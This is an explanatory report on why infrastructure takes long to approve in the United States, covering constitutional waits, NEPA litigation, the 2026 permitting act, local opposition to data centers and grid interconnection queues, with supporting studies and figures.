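Ordinary legislation can't remove a wait that the constitution imposes on lawmakers. Swiss citizens have 100 days after the publication of a new federal act to collect 50,000 signatures and force a referendum. Parliament can put an urgent act into effect immediately, but only for a limited time. Abolishing the 100 days would require a constitutional amendment, which must win a majority of both voters and cantons in a national vote.

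Australia requires at least two months between parliament's approval of a constitutional amendment and the referendum on it. In Denmark, parliament must pass an amendment and pass it again after an election, and voters must then approve it in a referendum. Even if every Dane already supported the amendment, it would still have to go through all of these steps, though the government could call the election early.

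The US Constitution sets no minimum time for its own amendment. The fastest amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, took 100 days from Congress's approval to ratification by the states in 1971. The Constitution generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their property. It doesn't specify how many days, so Congress could probably cut many 60-day periods to 10. But a court might strike down a law that left no time to respond.

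Even these constitutional waits could be over within months if everyone agreed. Denmark last amended its constitution in 1953.

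## Lawsuits, veto points and procedural rights

Unlike a fixed waiting period, a lawsuit has no known end date. It can begin after the last permit arrives and go on for years. A *veto point* is a person, body or court whose refusal or delay can stop a project. Examples include a state agency that has to certify a pipeline, and a landowner who won't sell if the law gives the builder no power to take the land.

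A *procedural right* entitles someone to certain steps in a decision, such as advance notice, a chance to comment or a study of the consequences, but not to a particular result. A neighbor with a right to comment on a solar plant can't stop it by commenting. The right becomes a veto point only if the neighbor can go to court when the agency ignores it, and the court can then halt the project. Much of the dispute over the 2026 permitting act was about the power of courts to halt projects.

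### How a lawsuit delays a project

Opponents who sue over an environmental review usually sue the agency that approved the project, not the company building it. They might argue that the agency ignored a better site or underestimated the harm to a river.

The most direct delay comes from an *injunction*, a court order to stop work. A *preliminary injunction* applies while the case is going on. To get one, challengers generally must show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer irreversible harm, and that stopping work is fair to the other side and in the public interest.

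If the court finds an error at the end of the case, it can *remand* the decision, sending it back to the agency to fix. It may also *vacate* the approval, which cancels it. The company can keep building after a remand alone while the agency corrects its study, but after a vacatur it has to wait for a new decision, which opponents can also challenge.

A lawsuit can delay a project even without a court order, because many lenders would rather wait until the case is over. Joule Post estimates that a 500-megawatt solar plant costs about $845 million. If a company had borrowed all of that and a court then stopped the plant for 15 months, interest at 8 percent would come to about $85 million. Cape Wind, a company that proposed a wind farm off the coast of Massachusetts in 2001, won most of the many suits against it. But it missed a deadline at the end of 2014 to arrange its financing, and two utilities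 then canceled their contracts to buy its power. The company blamed the litigation.

The threat of lawsuits also lengthens reviews that nobody ends up challenging. Agency staff who expect to be sued study unlikely effects and write extra chapters so that a judge can't fault them for omissions. Nobody records which chapters were added for this reason, so the extra work is hard to measure. A language model could draft such chapters quickly, but opponents could use the same model to search them for mistakes.

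Fast construction would change which of these delays matter. If machines built the invented project from the first section in 2.4 months instead of 24, they would finish before most courts reached a judgment. To prevent the damage, a court would have to issue a preliminary injunction almost at once.

### The arithmetic of many approvals

In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky examined a federal jobs program in Oakland, California, that had money and wide support but achieved little. They counted 70 separate agreements the program needed. Even if each had a 99 percent chance of success, the chance of getting all 70 would be about 50 percent.

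The same multiplication applies to deadlines. If a project needs eight approvals, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all eight do is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each approval would need a 98.7 percent chance of arriving on time.

The 43 percent figure rests on the strong assumption that delays are independent. If approvals were late only because of government shutdowns that delayed all eight together, the chance of no delay would be 90 percent. At the other extreme, if no two approvals were late on the same project, it would be 20 percent. Real approvals often share a cause of delay, such as a sloppy application or a shortage of biologists, so 43 percent is probably too pessimistic.

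Refusals are also less final than the multiplication implies. The political scientist Elinor Bowen pointed out in 1982 that people often try again after an agency turns them down. If an applicant has two independent tries at each of eight approvals, with a 90 percent chance on each try, the chance of getting all eight is 92 percent. Trying again lowers the risk of a final refusal but adds delay.

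A second model covers how long the reviews take. Suppose eight reviews start on the same day and each takes 12 months on average. The owner can't build until the slowest one is finished. Assume also that the durations follow an *exponential distribution*, which means a review's chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long it has already run.

With eight reviews under way, the first one finishes after an average of 12/8 months, or 1.5. Seven are left, and the next finishes after another 12/7 months. Continuing down to the last review gives

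12 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 12 × 2.72 ≈ 32.6 months

So the slowest of eight reviews, each averaging one year, takes nearly three years on average. If Congress abolished one of the eight, only the 1/8 would drop out of the sum, saving 1.5 months, or about 5 percent. Abolishing four would save 7.6 months. The final term, the time when only one review is left, accounts for 12 months. Removing the review that would finish last, if someone could identify it in advance, would therefore save eight times as much as removing one at random.

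Real review times vary less than the exponential model implies. In that model, a review with a mean of 12 months has an 8 percent chance of finishing in the first month, which is hardly possible for a serious study. Shared causes of delay also bring the slowest review closer to the average. If every review took exactly 12 months, abolishing one would save no time. Under either assumption, removing one of many similar reviews does little to bring the opening date forward, though removing one that is usually the slowest helps a great deal.

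### How often opponents sue, and how long it takes

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020), a review of 1,499 federal court cases from 2001 to 2013, estimated that only about one NEPA decision in 450 ended up in court. Most NEPA decisions, though, were too minor to be worth suing over.

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) examined 355 large projects for which agencies completed environmental impact statements (EISs) between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 percent of the projects in court before they were built, and 89 percent of the suits included a NEPA claim. The litigation rate was 31 percent for transmission lines, 38 percent for wind farms, 50 percent for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar plants.

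Resources for the Future found that nearly a third of solar projects and about half of wind projects were challenged in court, a lower rate for solar and a higher one for wind than Bennon and Wilson found. Joule Post reports these rates and the institute's finding that projects challenged in court took 53 months to reach operation, against 38 months for the others. The solar rates may differ because Bennon and Wilson's sample ended in 2018 and included many of the first big plants in the western deserts, which were especially controversial.

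*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (Chiappa et al., 2024) covers 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Chiappa and colleagues wrote it for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting. Agencies won about 80 percent of the cases, and the appeals court ruled an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its review. For energy projects, agencies won 71 percent, and the average was 3.9 years.

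| Study | Sample | Share of projects or decisions that opponents took to court | Time | Agencies won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 cases, 2001–2013 | About 0.2% of NEPA decisions | – | – |
| Bennon and Wilson | 355 energy and transport projects with an EIS, 2010–2018 | 28% | – | – |
| Resources for the Future | Solar and wind projects with an EIS | Nearly 1/3 of solar, 1/2 of wind | 53 months to operation if challenged, 38 if not | – |
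| Chiappa and colleagues | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | All, by design | 4.2 years from review to ruling | About 80% |

The 3.9 years for energy projects is the time until the case ended, though people in public debate often treat it as the delay that a lawsuit causes, as Joule Post does. A company that had its permit and faced no injunction could build during those years if its lenders let it. The sample also leaves out suits that ended in a lower court, which were probably quicker.

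The 15-month gap between challenged and unchallenged projects is a better estimate of the delay, though it may be too high because opponents choose the most controversial projects, which would probably have been slow without a lawsuit. But the 53 months exclude projects that lawsuits stopped before they began operating. The gap also doesn't reflect the extra chapters that agencies write to protect themselves, because agencies write them for both groups.

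If 28 percent of large projects face a suit and each suit delays a project by 15 months, the average delay is about four months per project. Most projects would have no delay from lawsuits, while the rest would lose more than a year. Adding 15 months to the hypothetical project's schedule lengthens it by a quarter at today's speeds, and by more than half once design and construction are ten times faster.

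### The Supreme Court tells judges to defer

In December 2021, the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railroad regulator, approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Board's environmental impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long. Eagle County, Colorado, which expected the oil trains to pass through, sued together with environmental groups. In August 2023, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, vacated the approval. It held, among other things, that the Board should have studied the effects of extra drilling in Utah and extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

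The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on 29 May 2025. As Bookbinder summarizes the decision, the EIS didn't have to cover the drilling or the refining, and courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and how well they describe them. The majority added that a flaw in an EIS does not by itself justify vacating an approval, unless the agency might have decided differently without the flaw. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject a railroad because of what others would do with the oil.

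Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion, complained that aggressive judges had led agencies to prepare ever longer statements. If agencies trust the new standard, they can leave out some of the chapters they used to write to protect themselves from lawsuits. Shorter statements could save more time than the change in court rulings, since every EIS would be affected. But cautious agency lawyers may take years to trust the standard.

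All the litigation figures above predate this decision, so they probably understate how often agencies will win from now on. They may not overstate by much how long future lawsuits will take, since the railroad's supporters won but the ruling came 41 months after the approval.

### Lawsuits under the 2026 permitting act

The 2026 permitting act goes further than the Supreme Court did. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary by a clean-energy group that backed the bill, presents the act as a way to stop years of lawsuits from killing approved projects. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged, so analyses of the Senate version also apply to the law.

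| Rule for NEPA lawsuits | Before | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for filing | Up to 6 years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | Anyone whom the decision harms, over any issue that somebody raised in comments | People who raised the issue in their own comments and allege direct harm |
| Preliminary injunction | Possible | Not for a NEPA violation alone |
| Remedy for a flawed review | Remand, with or without canceling the approval | Remand only, and the approval stays in effect |
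| First court | Usually a district court | An appeals court |

The 150-day limit may be one of the less important changes, though it attracted the most attention. Even Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, doesn't think it matters much, because people who followed a review have plenty of time to decide whether to sue and try to file quickly anyway. The old six-year limit also had exceptions. Highway projects have had a 150-day limit since 2012, and FAST-41 projects had two years.

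The shorter limit on filing suit mainly helps with lenders. A bank that worried about a suit in year five now has to worry for only 150 days, though a very cautious one will wait until they have passed before lending. For a plant that machines can build in 2.4 months, that wait would be twice as long as construction.

The limit applies to any suit filed on or after 3 December 2026, according to Joule Post. Read literally, it may already have barred suits over reviews that agencies completed before early July, though courts may have to settle that. ENR and EPW Democrats explain that the rule on comments, by contrast, exempts projects whose comment periods came before the signing.

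Bookbinder objects that the rule on comments will trap people who skip an issue because another group has already raised it, then learn that only that group can sue over it. He writes that two energy laws with a similar rule have caused this problem for years. People could protect themselves by commenting on everything, but that would give agencies even more machine-written comments to answer.

The act's limits on remedies matter most. Under the act, the Utah railroad would have kept its approval through the NEPA dispute, although the D.C. Circuit also faulted the endangered species review, which falls under a different law. In a memo written for an advocacy group that supported the bill and published with C2ES Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026), lawyers at Arnold & Porter conclude that the act mostly does not change the relief courts can grant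 under the laws that govern the permits themselves. They expect NEPA studies to remain important as evidence when agencies defend those permits.

Opponents will therefore probably rely more on laws such as the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. Bennon and Wilson found that 89 percent of suits included a NEPA claim, but many of those suits also made other claims, so the act may stop a smaller share. The act also weakens some of these alternatives. For example, a state now needs clear and convincing evidence to refuse a water quality certification.

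Sending cases straight to an appeals court removes one round of litigation. Most cases will go to the appeals court for the project's region, but the D.C. Circuit will hear challenges to agency regulations and to projects under the Natural Gas Act and the Federal Power Act, as ENR and EPW Democrats note. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* caution that this may not produce faster results. Appeals courts have their own queues, and the act doesn't add any judges.

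Developers get new grounds to sue. In a letter to the House, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026) warn that a company could recover 50 to 100 percent of its construction costs from taxpayers by showing a substantial rise in denials for its type of project. The summary by ENR and EPW Democrats describes a narrower right, under which the denial has to be in bad faith and the government can answer with a lawful reason for the pattern. Either version gives officials another reason to approve projects.

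### Whether procedure has become the obstacle

In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), the political scientist Robert Kagan used the title phrase for the American way of settling such disputes, in which private parties and their lawyers, rather than officials, drive much of how the government makes and applies policy. One of his main examples is Oakland's harbor, which the port needed to deepen for larger container ships. Agencies, fishermen and environmental groups fought for years over where to dump the mud, and dredging to the planned depth wasn't finished until the mid-1990s. Each objection had some merit, but nobody had the authority to weigh them all and decide.

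Kagan argues that other rich democracies achieve comparable protection with fewer lawsuits because they trust officials to make the final decision. He attributes the American reliance on lawsuits to a public that wants government to fix many problems but distrusts its power, and so divides that power and lets citizens check it in court. He also credits the American system with being open to new claims and to people whom officials would rather ignore.

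In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley disputes the belief that more procedure makes agencies more legitimate and harder for industry to capture. He argues that procedures use up staff time and favor the status quo, so they hurt an agency that wants to clean up pollution as much as one that wants to permit a mine. Companies with good lawyers are also best placed to exploit them. He thinks reformers should ask what each procedure achieves in practice and be willing to drop those that achieve little.

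Defenders of lawsuits reply that agencies make mistakes and don't always admit them. In 1996, a federal appeals court found that the agencies planning a dam in West Virginia had exaggerated its benefits by counting all the expected visitors to the new lake as a gain, although some would only have switched from lakes nearby. The suit delayed the dam and led the agencies to correct the error, but their new study still concluded that the dam was worthwhile, and they won the next case in 1999.

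Other suits have changed the outcome. In 2020, another appeals court canceled an air permit for a pipeline's compressor station in Union Hill, Virginia, a largely Black community that freed slaves had founded after the Civil War. State officials had approved the station without properly assessing its effects on the people living next to it. The residents had lost before the state board, and only a court could still make officials respond to them. The companies gave up the whole pipeline six months after the ruling, for several reasons.

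In *S. 5653, "Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act"* (Campbell and Brown, 2026), a letter about the bill as introduced, nine state attorneys general objected first to its intrusion on states' rights. They also feared that it would "add to historical inequities" and make it harder for states, communities and Indigenous peoples to protect residents' health. But powerful people can sue too. William Koch, a billionaire with a house on the coast nearby, chaired the main group fighting Cape Wind. In the sample that Chiappa and colleagues studied, advocacy organizations brought 72 percent of the challenges. Some of these organizations represent poor communities, but the organizations choose which communities to represent.

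The agencies' high win rate doesn't prove that most suits are baseless, as critics of litigation claim. Agencies may win because the fear of a suit made them careful, and a 71 percent win rate in energy cases still means that they lost more than a quarter. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that without real remedies the law becomes almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith. If he is right, reviews will get worse in the next few years, and the win rate might not show it, because fewer people will sue.

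Bookbinder shares that worry, but he concedes that agencies usually reach the same decision after a court sends a review back, which weakens the claim that NEPA suits improve decisions. The threat of a suit may have a larger effect, because a developer may move a road or pay for a wetland to avoid one. Such offers are worthwhile to developers because neighbors can delay a project, and the act takes away most of that power under NEPA while leaving the right to comment.

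Congress could have reduced delay while keeping more of the protection. For instance, it could have set a short deadline for courts to rule and still let them cancel an approval when the error was serious. A builder with very fast machines could tolerate a three-month case, but the neighbors would need the court to be able to stop work during that time, because otherwise the plant would be built before the ruling. Vladeck (2026), in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, shared Earthjustice's objection that the bill had no hearing. Without one, Congress had little opportunity to compare such alternatives before it voted.

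## Local and state consent in the dispute over data centers

The 2026 permitting act mainly changes what federal agencies and courts do. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run AI systems and other online services, and building one often requires nothing from either. The developer needs the consent of a town or county, a state and a utility, and in 2026 residents across the country pressed those bodies to refuse.

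### The approvals a data center needs

Suppose a company wants to build a data center on farmland outside a small town. The local zoning code allows only farming there, so the company asks for a rezoning. A planning commission, usually made up of appointed residents, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. Then the elected council votes. The company also needs several other approvals, though the details vary by state.

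| Approval | Who usually grants it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special permit | City council or county board | Whether a data center may stand on the land |
| Site plan | Planning commission or its staff | Layout, height, noise barriers, distance from homes |
| Water supply and wastewater | Local water utility, and a state agency for large withdrawals or discharges | How much water the site may use and where it goes afterward |
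| Air permit | State or local air agency | Emissions from backup generators and on-site gas plants |
| Electricity agreement | The utility, under rates that a state commission approves | How much power the site gets and who pays for new equipment |

A council has the most freedom over a rezoning, because courts generally treat rezoning as lawmaking and let the council refuse for almost any reason related to public welfare. In many places, residents can also force a referendum on a rezoning the council has approved. Officials have less freedom over a site plan, because they generally have to approve one that meets the written standards.

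Federal reform affects few of these decisions. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) point out in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that the vast majority of data center projects are on private land, where developers need permission from state and local authorities. NEPA would apply if, for example, a developer wanted federal land or a federal permit to fill a wetland. State agencies usually issue even the air permits that federal law requires.

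The act may still help data centers indirectly, since experts expect it to speed up the power lines that connect them to the grid. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects the claims that the bill would do nothing for data centers and that it was an unqualified gift to them.

### What "blocked or delayed" covers

Liu and colleagues report that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers in the first half of 2026, with about $198 billion in planned investment. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, compiled the count by searching local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements.

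Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers disputes up to March 2025. It defines a project as *blocked* if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. A project is *delayed* if the developer is still seeking approval but the original timetable has been disrupted, for example by a longer review, a temporary refusal, a lawsuit or a redesign.

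The report sets no minimum length for a delay. In Powhatan County, Virginia, the planning commission deferred a $3 billion project in July 2024, and the county approved it that October by three votes to two. The report still listed the project as delayed in March 2025.

A blocked project may also reappear nearby. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Arizona in May 2024 after residents opposed the rezoning. Three months later, with the mayor's support, it announced a similar project in the same area. Data Center Watch counts the second plan as a separate project, so the first still accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion it lists as blocked. It warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, because power supply, regulation and the market also affect projects.

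| Source of count | Period in 2026 | What it covers | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–June | Blocked or delayed | At least 106 | $198 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

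Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the first-quarter figures, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter ones. The two investment figures add up to the half-year total, but the project counts add up to 120, while the half-year count is 106. If 14 projects had appeared in both quarters, removing the duplicates should also have lowered the investment total. The half-year count is therefore best read as somewhat over a hundred.

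Relae, which tracks these disputes, counts only projects that opposition stopped. It counted 16 in one quarter, up from seven in the same quarter a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

The United States had more than 3,000 data centers operating in February 2026 and at least 1,500 in development, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). The 106 disputed projects would be about 7 percent of those in development. The share is much higher among large projects. TechSpot reports that the large projects affected in the second quarter made up more than half of those that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The true share is probably lower, because a group that looks for disputes may overlook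 large projects that nobody contests.

Companies continue to propose giant data centers despite opposition. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals worldwide in the first half of the year, each for more than 100 megawatts, and describes the numbers as historically high.

### A refusal in Missouri and a redesign in Virginia

Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data center in Peculiar, a small city in Missouri. By June 2024, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar was campaigning against it over noise, the view and property values. In August, the city's elected board sent the proposal back to the planning commission. On 3 October, the commission announced an ordinance that removed data centers from the city's zoning code, effective 17 October, which ended the project.

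The dispute lasted about four months. The outcome changed when the city stopped considering Diode's proposal on its own and prohibited data centers of any design. After that, Diode could not save the project by offering a quieter building.

In Henrico County, Virginia, the company DC Blox had more room to adapt. It proposed up to 195,000 square feet of data center space, but the planning commission deferred the plan in July 2024 over noise and appearance, and DC Blox withdrew it in November. In February 2025, the company returned with a single-story building a third of the size, farther from homes and on a part of the site that needed no rezoning. It still needed site plan approval, but it had avoided the rezoning vote, where the county had the most discretion. With very fast design, DC Blox could have proposed the smaller building in July and saved up to seven months.

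A dispute over a data center can continue after the developer wins the main vote. In November 2022, the planning commission in Fairfax County, Virginia, indefinitely deferred a $165 million project called Plaza 500. The developer filed again in February 2024 and won initial approval from the county board that September, 22 months after the deferral. Opponents then turned to the substation and power lines that the utility would have to build near homes.

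Local refusals are less of an obstacle to the industry than to any one project, because a data center can go in many places. If a company applied in five towns and each had an independent 30 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. A power line that had to cross all five towns would need all of them to agree, and the chance of that would be about 0.2 percent. The towns' decisions aren't independent in practice, though, because a national backlash lowers the chances everywhere.

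### Votes, bans and moratoria

A *moratorium* is a temporary ban, usually meant to give officials time to write new rules. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that states and localities increasingly adopt moratoriums before any developer has proposed a project.

Liu and colleagues report that voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers in November 2026, including at least 17 total bans. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) uses a slightly lower count from the election website Ballotpedia. By that count, voters in ten states decided 41 measures on 3 November, and 40 of the results went against data centers. But in 13 of the 41, a yes vote would have helped a data center, so at most 28 new restrictions can have passed. In the other results against data centers, voters rejected something a developer wanted, such as a rezoning.

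Ten of the 50 measures Montminy lists for the whole year are advisory questions with no legal force. The lopsided results also do not show what the average town would do. In a September count, citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, so the votes mostly took place where opponents were already organized.

A few hundred people can delay a very large project. In July, the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorized up to $50 billion in bonds for a data center's equipment and up to $5 billion more for land. Opponents collected 425 signatures against each decision and forced referendums, which the city scheduled for 1 December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The votes concern only the financing, but the petitions added a wait of more than four months.

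Hollis, Maine, will vote on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium. The wait would be fixed unless the town lifted the moratorium early. Six extra months would lengthen the hypothetical 60-month project by 10 percent, and the 27.6-month version with fast design and construction by 22 percent.

### Why residents object

The figure of three in five opponents comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 US adults between 20 July and 9 August, which asked how comfortable people would be with a new data center operating in their area. *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that six in ten would be uncomfortable. Discomfort is weaker than opposition, but other polls that asked about opposition found higher shares. Pluribus News reports that 71 percent told Gallup they opposed data center construction in their area, more than the 63 percent who opposed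 nuclear plants when that opposition peaked in 2001.

Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares the Pew results with those from January.

| Share who call data centers "mostly bad" for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Nearby residents' quality of life | 30% | 49% |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% |
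| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% |

People are less negative about data centers' effects on jobs and taxes. In January, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* found that 25 percent thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs, and 23 percent thought they were mostly good for tax revenue.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data center rose 12 points after March, while expectations of AI and views on regulating it hardly moved. General dislike of AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase.

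The concern about electricity bills is reasonable, because when a utility builds lines and power plants for one very large customer, regulators may spread some of the cost over everyone's rates. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said of that cost, "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Whether that happens depends on the rates a state sets, so a town council can't decide it.

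The water objection is stronger at some sites than at others. Some data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, while closed-loop systems reuse it and need much less. Critics answer that a large enough site can strain a local supply even with efficient cooling. Air pollution matters most where developers build their own gas plants. Liu and colleagues cite a BloombergNEF estimate that completing all the gas plants now planned for data center sites would raise US emissions from electricity by about 10 percent from 2025 levels.

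Neighbors also have to live with the noise and the loss of open land, while most people who use the computers live elsewhere. A town that refuses a data center gives up tax revenue, but it may reasonably decide that the revenue isn't worth it. Opposition comes from both parties. In its first report, Data Center Watch counted 55 percent Republicans and 45 percent Democrats among politicians who publicly opposed large projects in their districts.

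Officials have reason to listen to voters about data centers. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month.

### What states can still do

States control air permits, water rights, electricity rates and often tax breaks for data centers. They also give towns their zoning powers, so a legislature could override local refusals if it wanted faster building. In 2026, however, most of the pressure was to slow or stop construction. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year, and lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, according to Data Center Watch. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York has since started what Governor Kathy Hochul's office calls the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very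 large) data centers.

The 2026 permitting act took away some state power over water quality. Under the Clean Water Act, a project that needs a federal permit to discharge into protected waters also needs the state to certify that it will meet the state's water standards. The 2026 act requires clear and convincing evidence to refuse certification. This will make it harder for states to refuse a pipeline that crosses dozens of streams, but a data center on dry farmland may never need the certificate. States and local utilities still decide separately how much water the data center may draw.

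Opponents of the gas plants planned for Meta's Louisiana data center rely heavily on state law. One of their lawyers told Liu and colleagues that the act would do nothing to stop such campaigns.

Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states, including Georgia, Texas and New Mexico, campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers, for example by requiring them to use renewable energy. Most will need their legislatures to pass a moratorium or a new energy requirement. But governors often appoint the heads of permitting agencies, which can examine applications more closely without a new law.

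### What developers offer in return

Amazon and some other developers have stopped circulating non-disclosure agreements about planned projects. The agreements had given them a reputation for backroom deals. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Liu and colleagues that he expects companies to add benefits that residents can see, such as paved roads, a new school or hospital improvements.

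The 2026 permitting act requires large data centers to pay infrastructure costs that might otherwise be added to household bills, though the details remain unclear. If the rule works, it removes one of the main objections to data centers. Because payment is required, developers can no longer present it as a favor to the town.

In principle, there is plenty of money for a bargain. The 106 disputed projects cost an average of about $1.9 billion. If one of them would earn 5 percent a year after paying for its financing, opening a year late costs the company about $95 million. In a town of 2,000 households, the company could offer each household up to $47,500 to avoid that delay and still come out ahead. (The 5 percent and the 2,000 households are made up.)

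It is hard for a data center company to win local consent by offering money. A company can't legally buy votes, so the money usually has to go through the town, and the people nearest the site may get little of it. Some residents also think money can't make up for constant noise or the loss of the countryside.

Neither local governments nor developers can be sure that a deal will last. King George County, Virginia, approved Amazon's $6 billion project in December 2023, along with a performance agreement and a tax break. Early in 2024, a newly elected county board voted to renegotiate. In April, it voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land, and the county and Amazon were still arguing in March 2025.

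No good evidence yet shows that these offers shorten approval. Tract and DC Blox returned with new plans within months of withdrawing, but Tract chose another site and DC Blox proposed a much smaller building, so neither case shows the effect of benefits alone. Comparing projects with and without offers would also mislead, because companies probably offer most where they expect the strongest opposition. A fair test would compare similar projects in similar towns, measure the time from the first request to the final approval, and include projects that developers withdrew.

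Ending secrecy could lengthen the official process at first, since opponents would hear of a project earlier and have more time to organize. It might still save time overall if the company learned of an objection that would stop the project before buying the land and finishing the design.

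## Queues for connection to the power grid

Even with town council approval and every permit, developers of data centers and power plants must still request a connection to the grid so that their facilities can receive or deliver electricity. An *interconnection queue* is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, sets the connection rules for large power plants in most of the United States. Regional grid operators and utilities apply them. The largest operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, plus Washington, D.C. Most of Texas is on a separate grid run by ERCOT, which FERC's connection rules don't cover.

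### From request to operation

Suppose a company wants to connect a 100-megawatt solar farm in Ohio. It sends PJM a request that gives the project's location, size and equipment. The company also pays a deposit and shows that it has the right to use the land.

PJM's engineers then carry out *impact studies*. They add the farm to a computer model of the grid, along with other plants that should be running by then, and simulate a hot afternoon or the failure of a major line. If something would overload, the grid needs an upgrade, such as a larger transformer, and the new plant's developer usually has to pay for it. A *facilities study* works out the equipment and the price in more detail. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* gives an average connection cost of $243 per kilowatt for solar, which would be about $24 million for this farm.

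If the company accepts the cost, it signs an *interconnection agreement*, a contract that settles who pays for what. The utility builds the upgrades, the company builds the farm, and after some tests the farm starts selling power. Companies can withdraw at any stage, and most do.

### How one withdrawal affects the projects behind it

Until recently, many operators studied requests one at a time in order of arrival. Suppose five 100-megawatt plants, A to E, want to connect at a substation that has room for 200 megawatts. A new $30 million transformer would make room for 300 more. A and B connect without paying for an upgrade. C is the first plant that doesn't fit, so it has to buy the transformer, and D and E use the room left over.

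If C withdraws, D becomes the first plant that doesn't fit. The engineers have to redo D's study, and D gets a $30 million bill that its investors didn't expect. If D also withdraws, the engineers have to redo E's study. Late withdrawals do the most damage because by then many other studies have been done on the assumption that the plant will be built.

Places in the queue used to be cheap. *Queued Up* (Seel 2025) explains that FERC designed the process in 2003 for a grid with fewer and larger power plants. A request required a $10,000 deposit, and a company that had no land yet could pay another $10,000 instead of securing a site first. The studies that followed a request were also the main way to find out what a connection would cost at a particular site.

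A developer who wanted one solar farm could therefore request connections at five sites, wait for the results and keep the cheapest. This made sense for the developer, but it meant withdrawing four of the five requests even if everything went well. An early place in the queue was also valuable, because plants like A and B paid for no upgrade.

### What the records show

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, collects queue records from grid operators and utilities that cover about 97 percent of US generating capacity. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) reports how long the plants that got built had waited.

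| Year the plant began operating | Median months from request to operation | Median months from agreement to operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | – | 11 |
| 2008 | 22 | – |
| 2015 | 36 | 19 |
| 2024 | 55 | 35 |

The lab's 2026 edition extends the data to the end of 2025. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, a trade group, 13 percent of the capacity that companies requested from 2000 to 2020 was running and 75 percent had withdrawn. The median time from request to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the time to operation exceeded five. Active requests totaled 2,061 gigawatts, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 at the end of 2023. Most of that capacity will never be built, but the total is still well above the roughly 1,320 gigawatts of all the country's power plants in 2024.

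The wait may have started to shrink. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, the company that gathers the lab's data, gives a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years for those that began in 2025. But the 2026 figure covers only six months, and a change in the mix of plants could also explain the drop.

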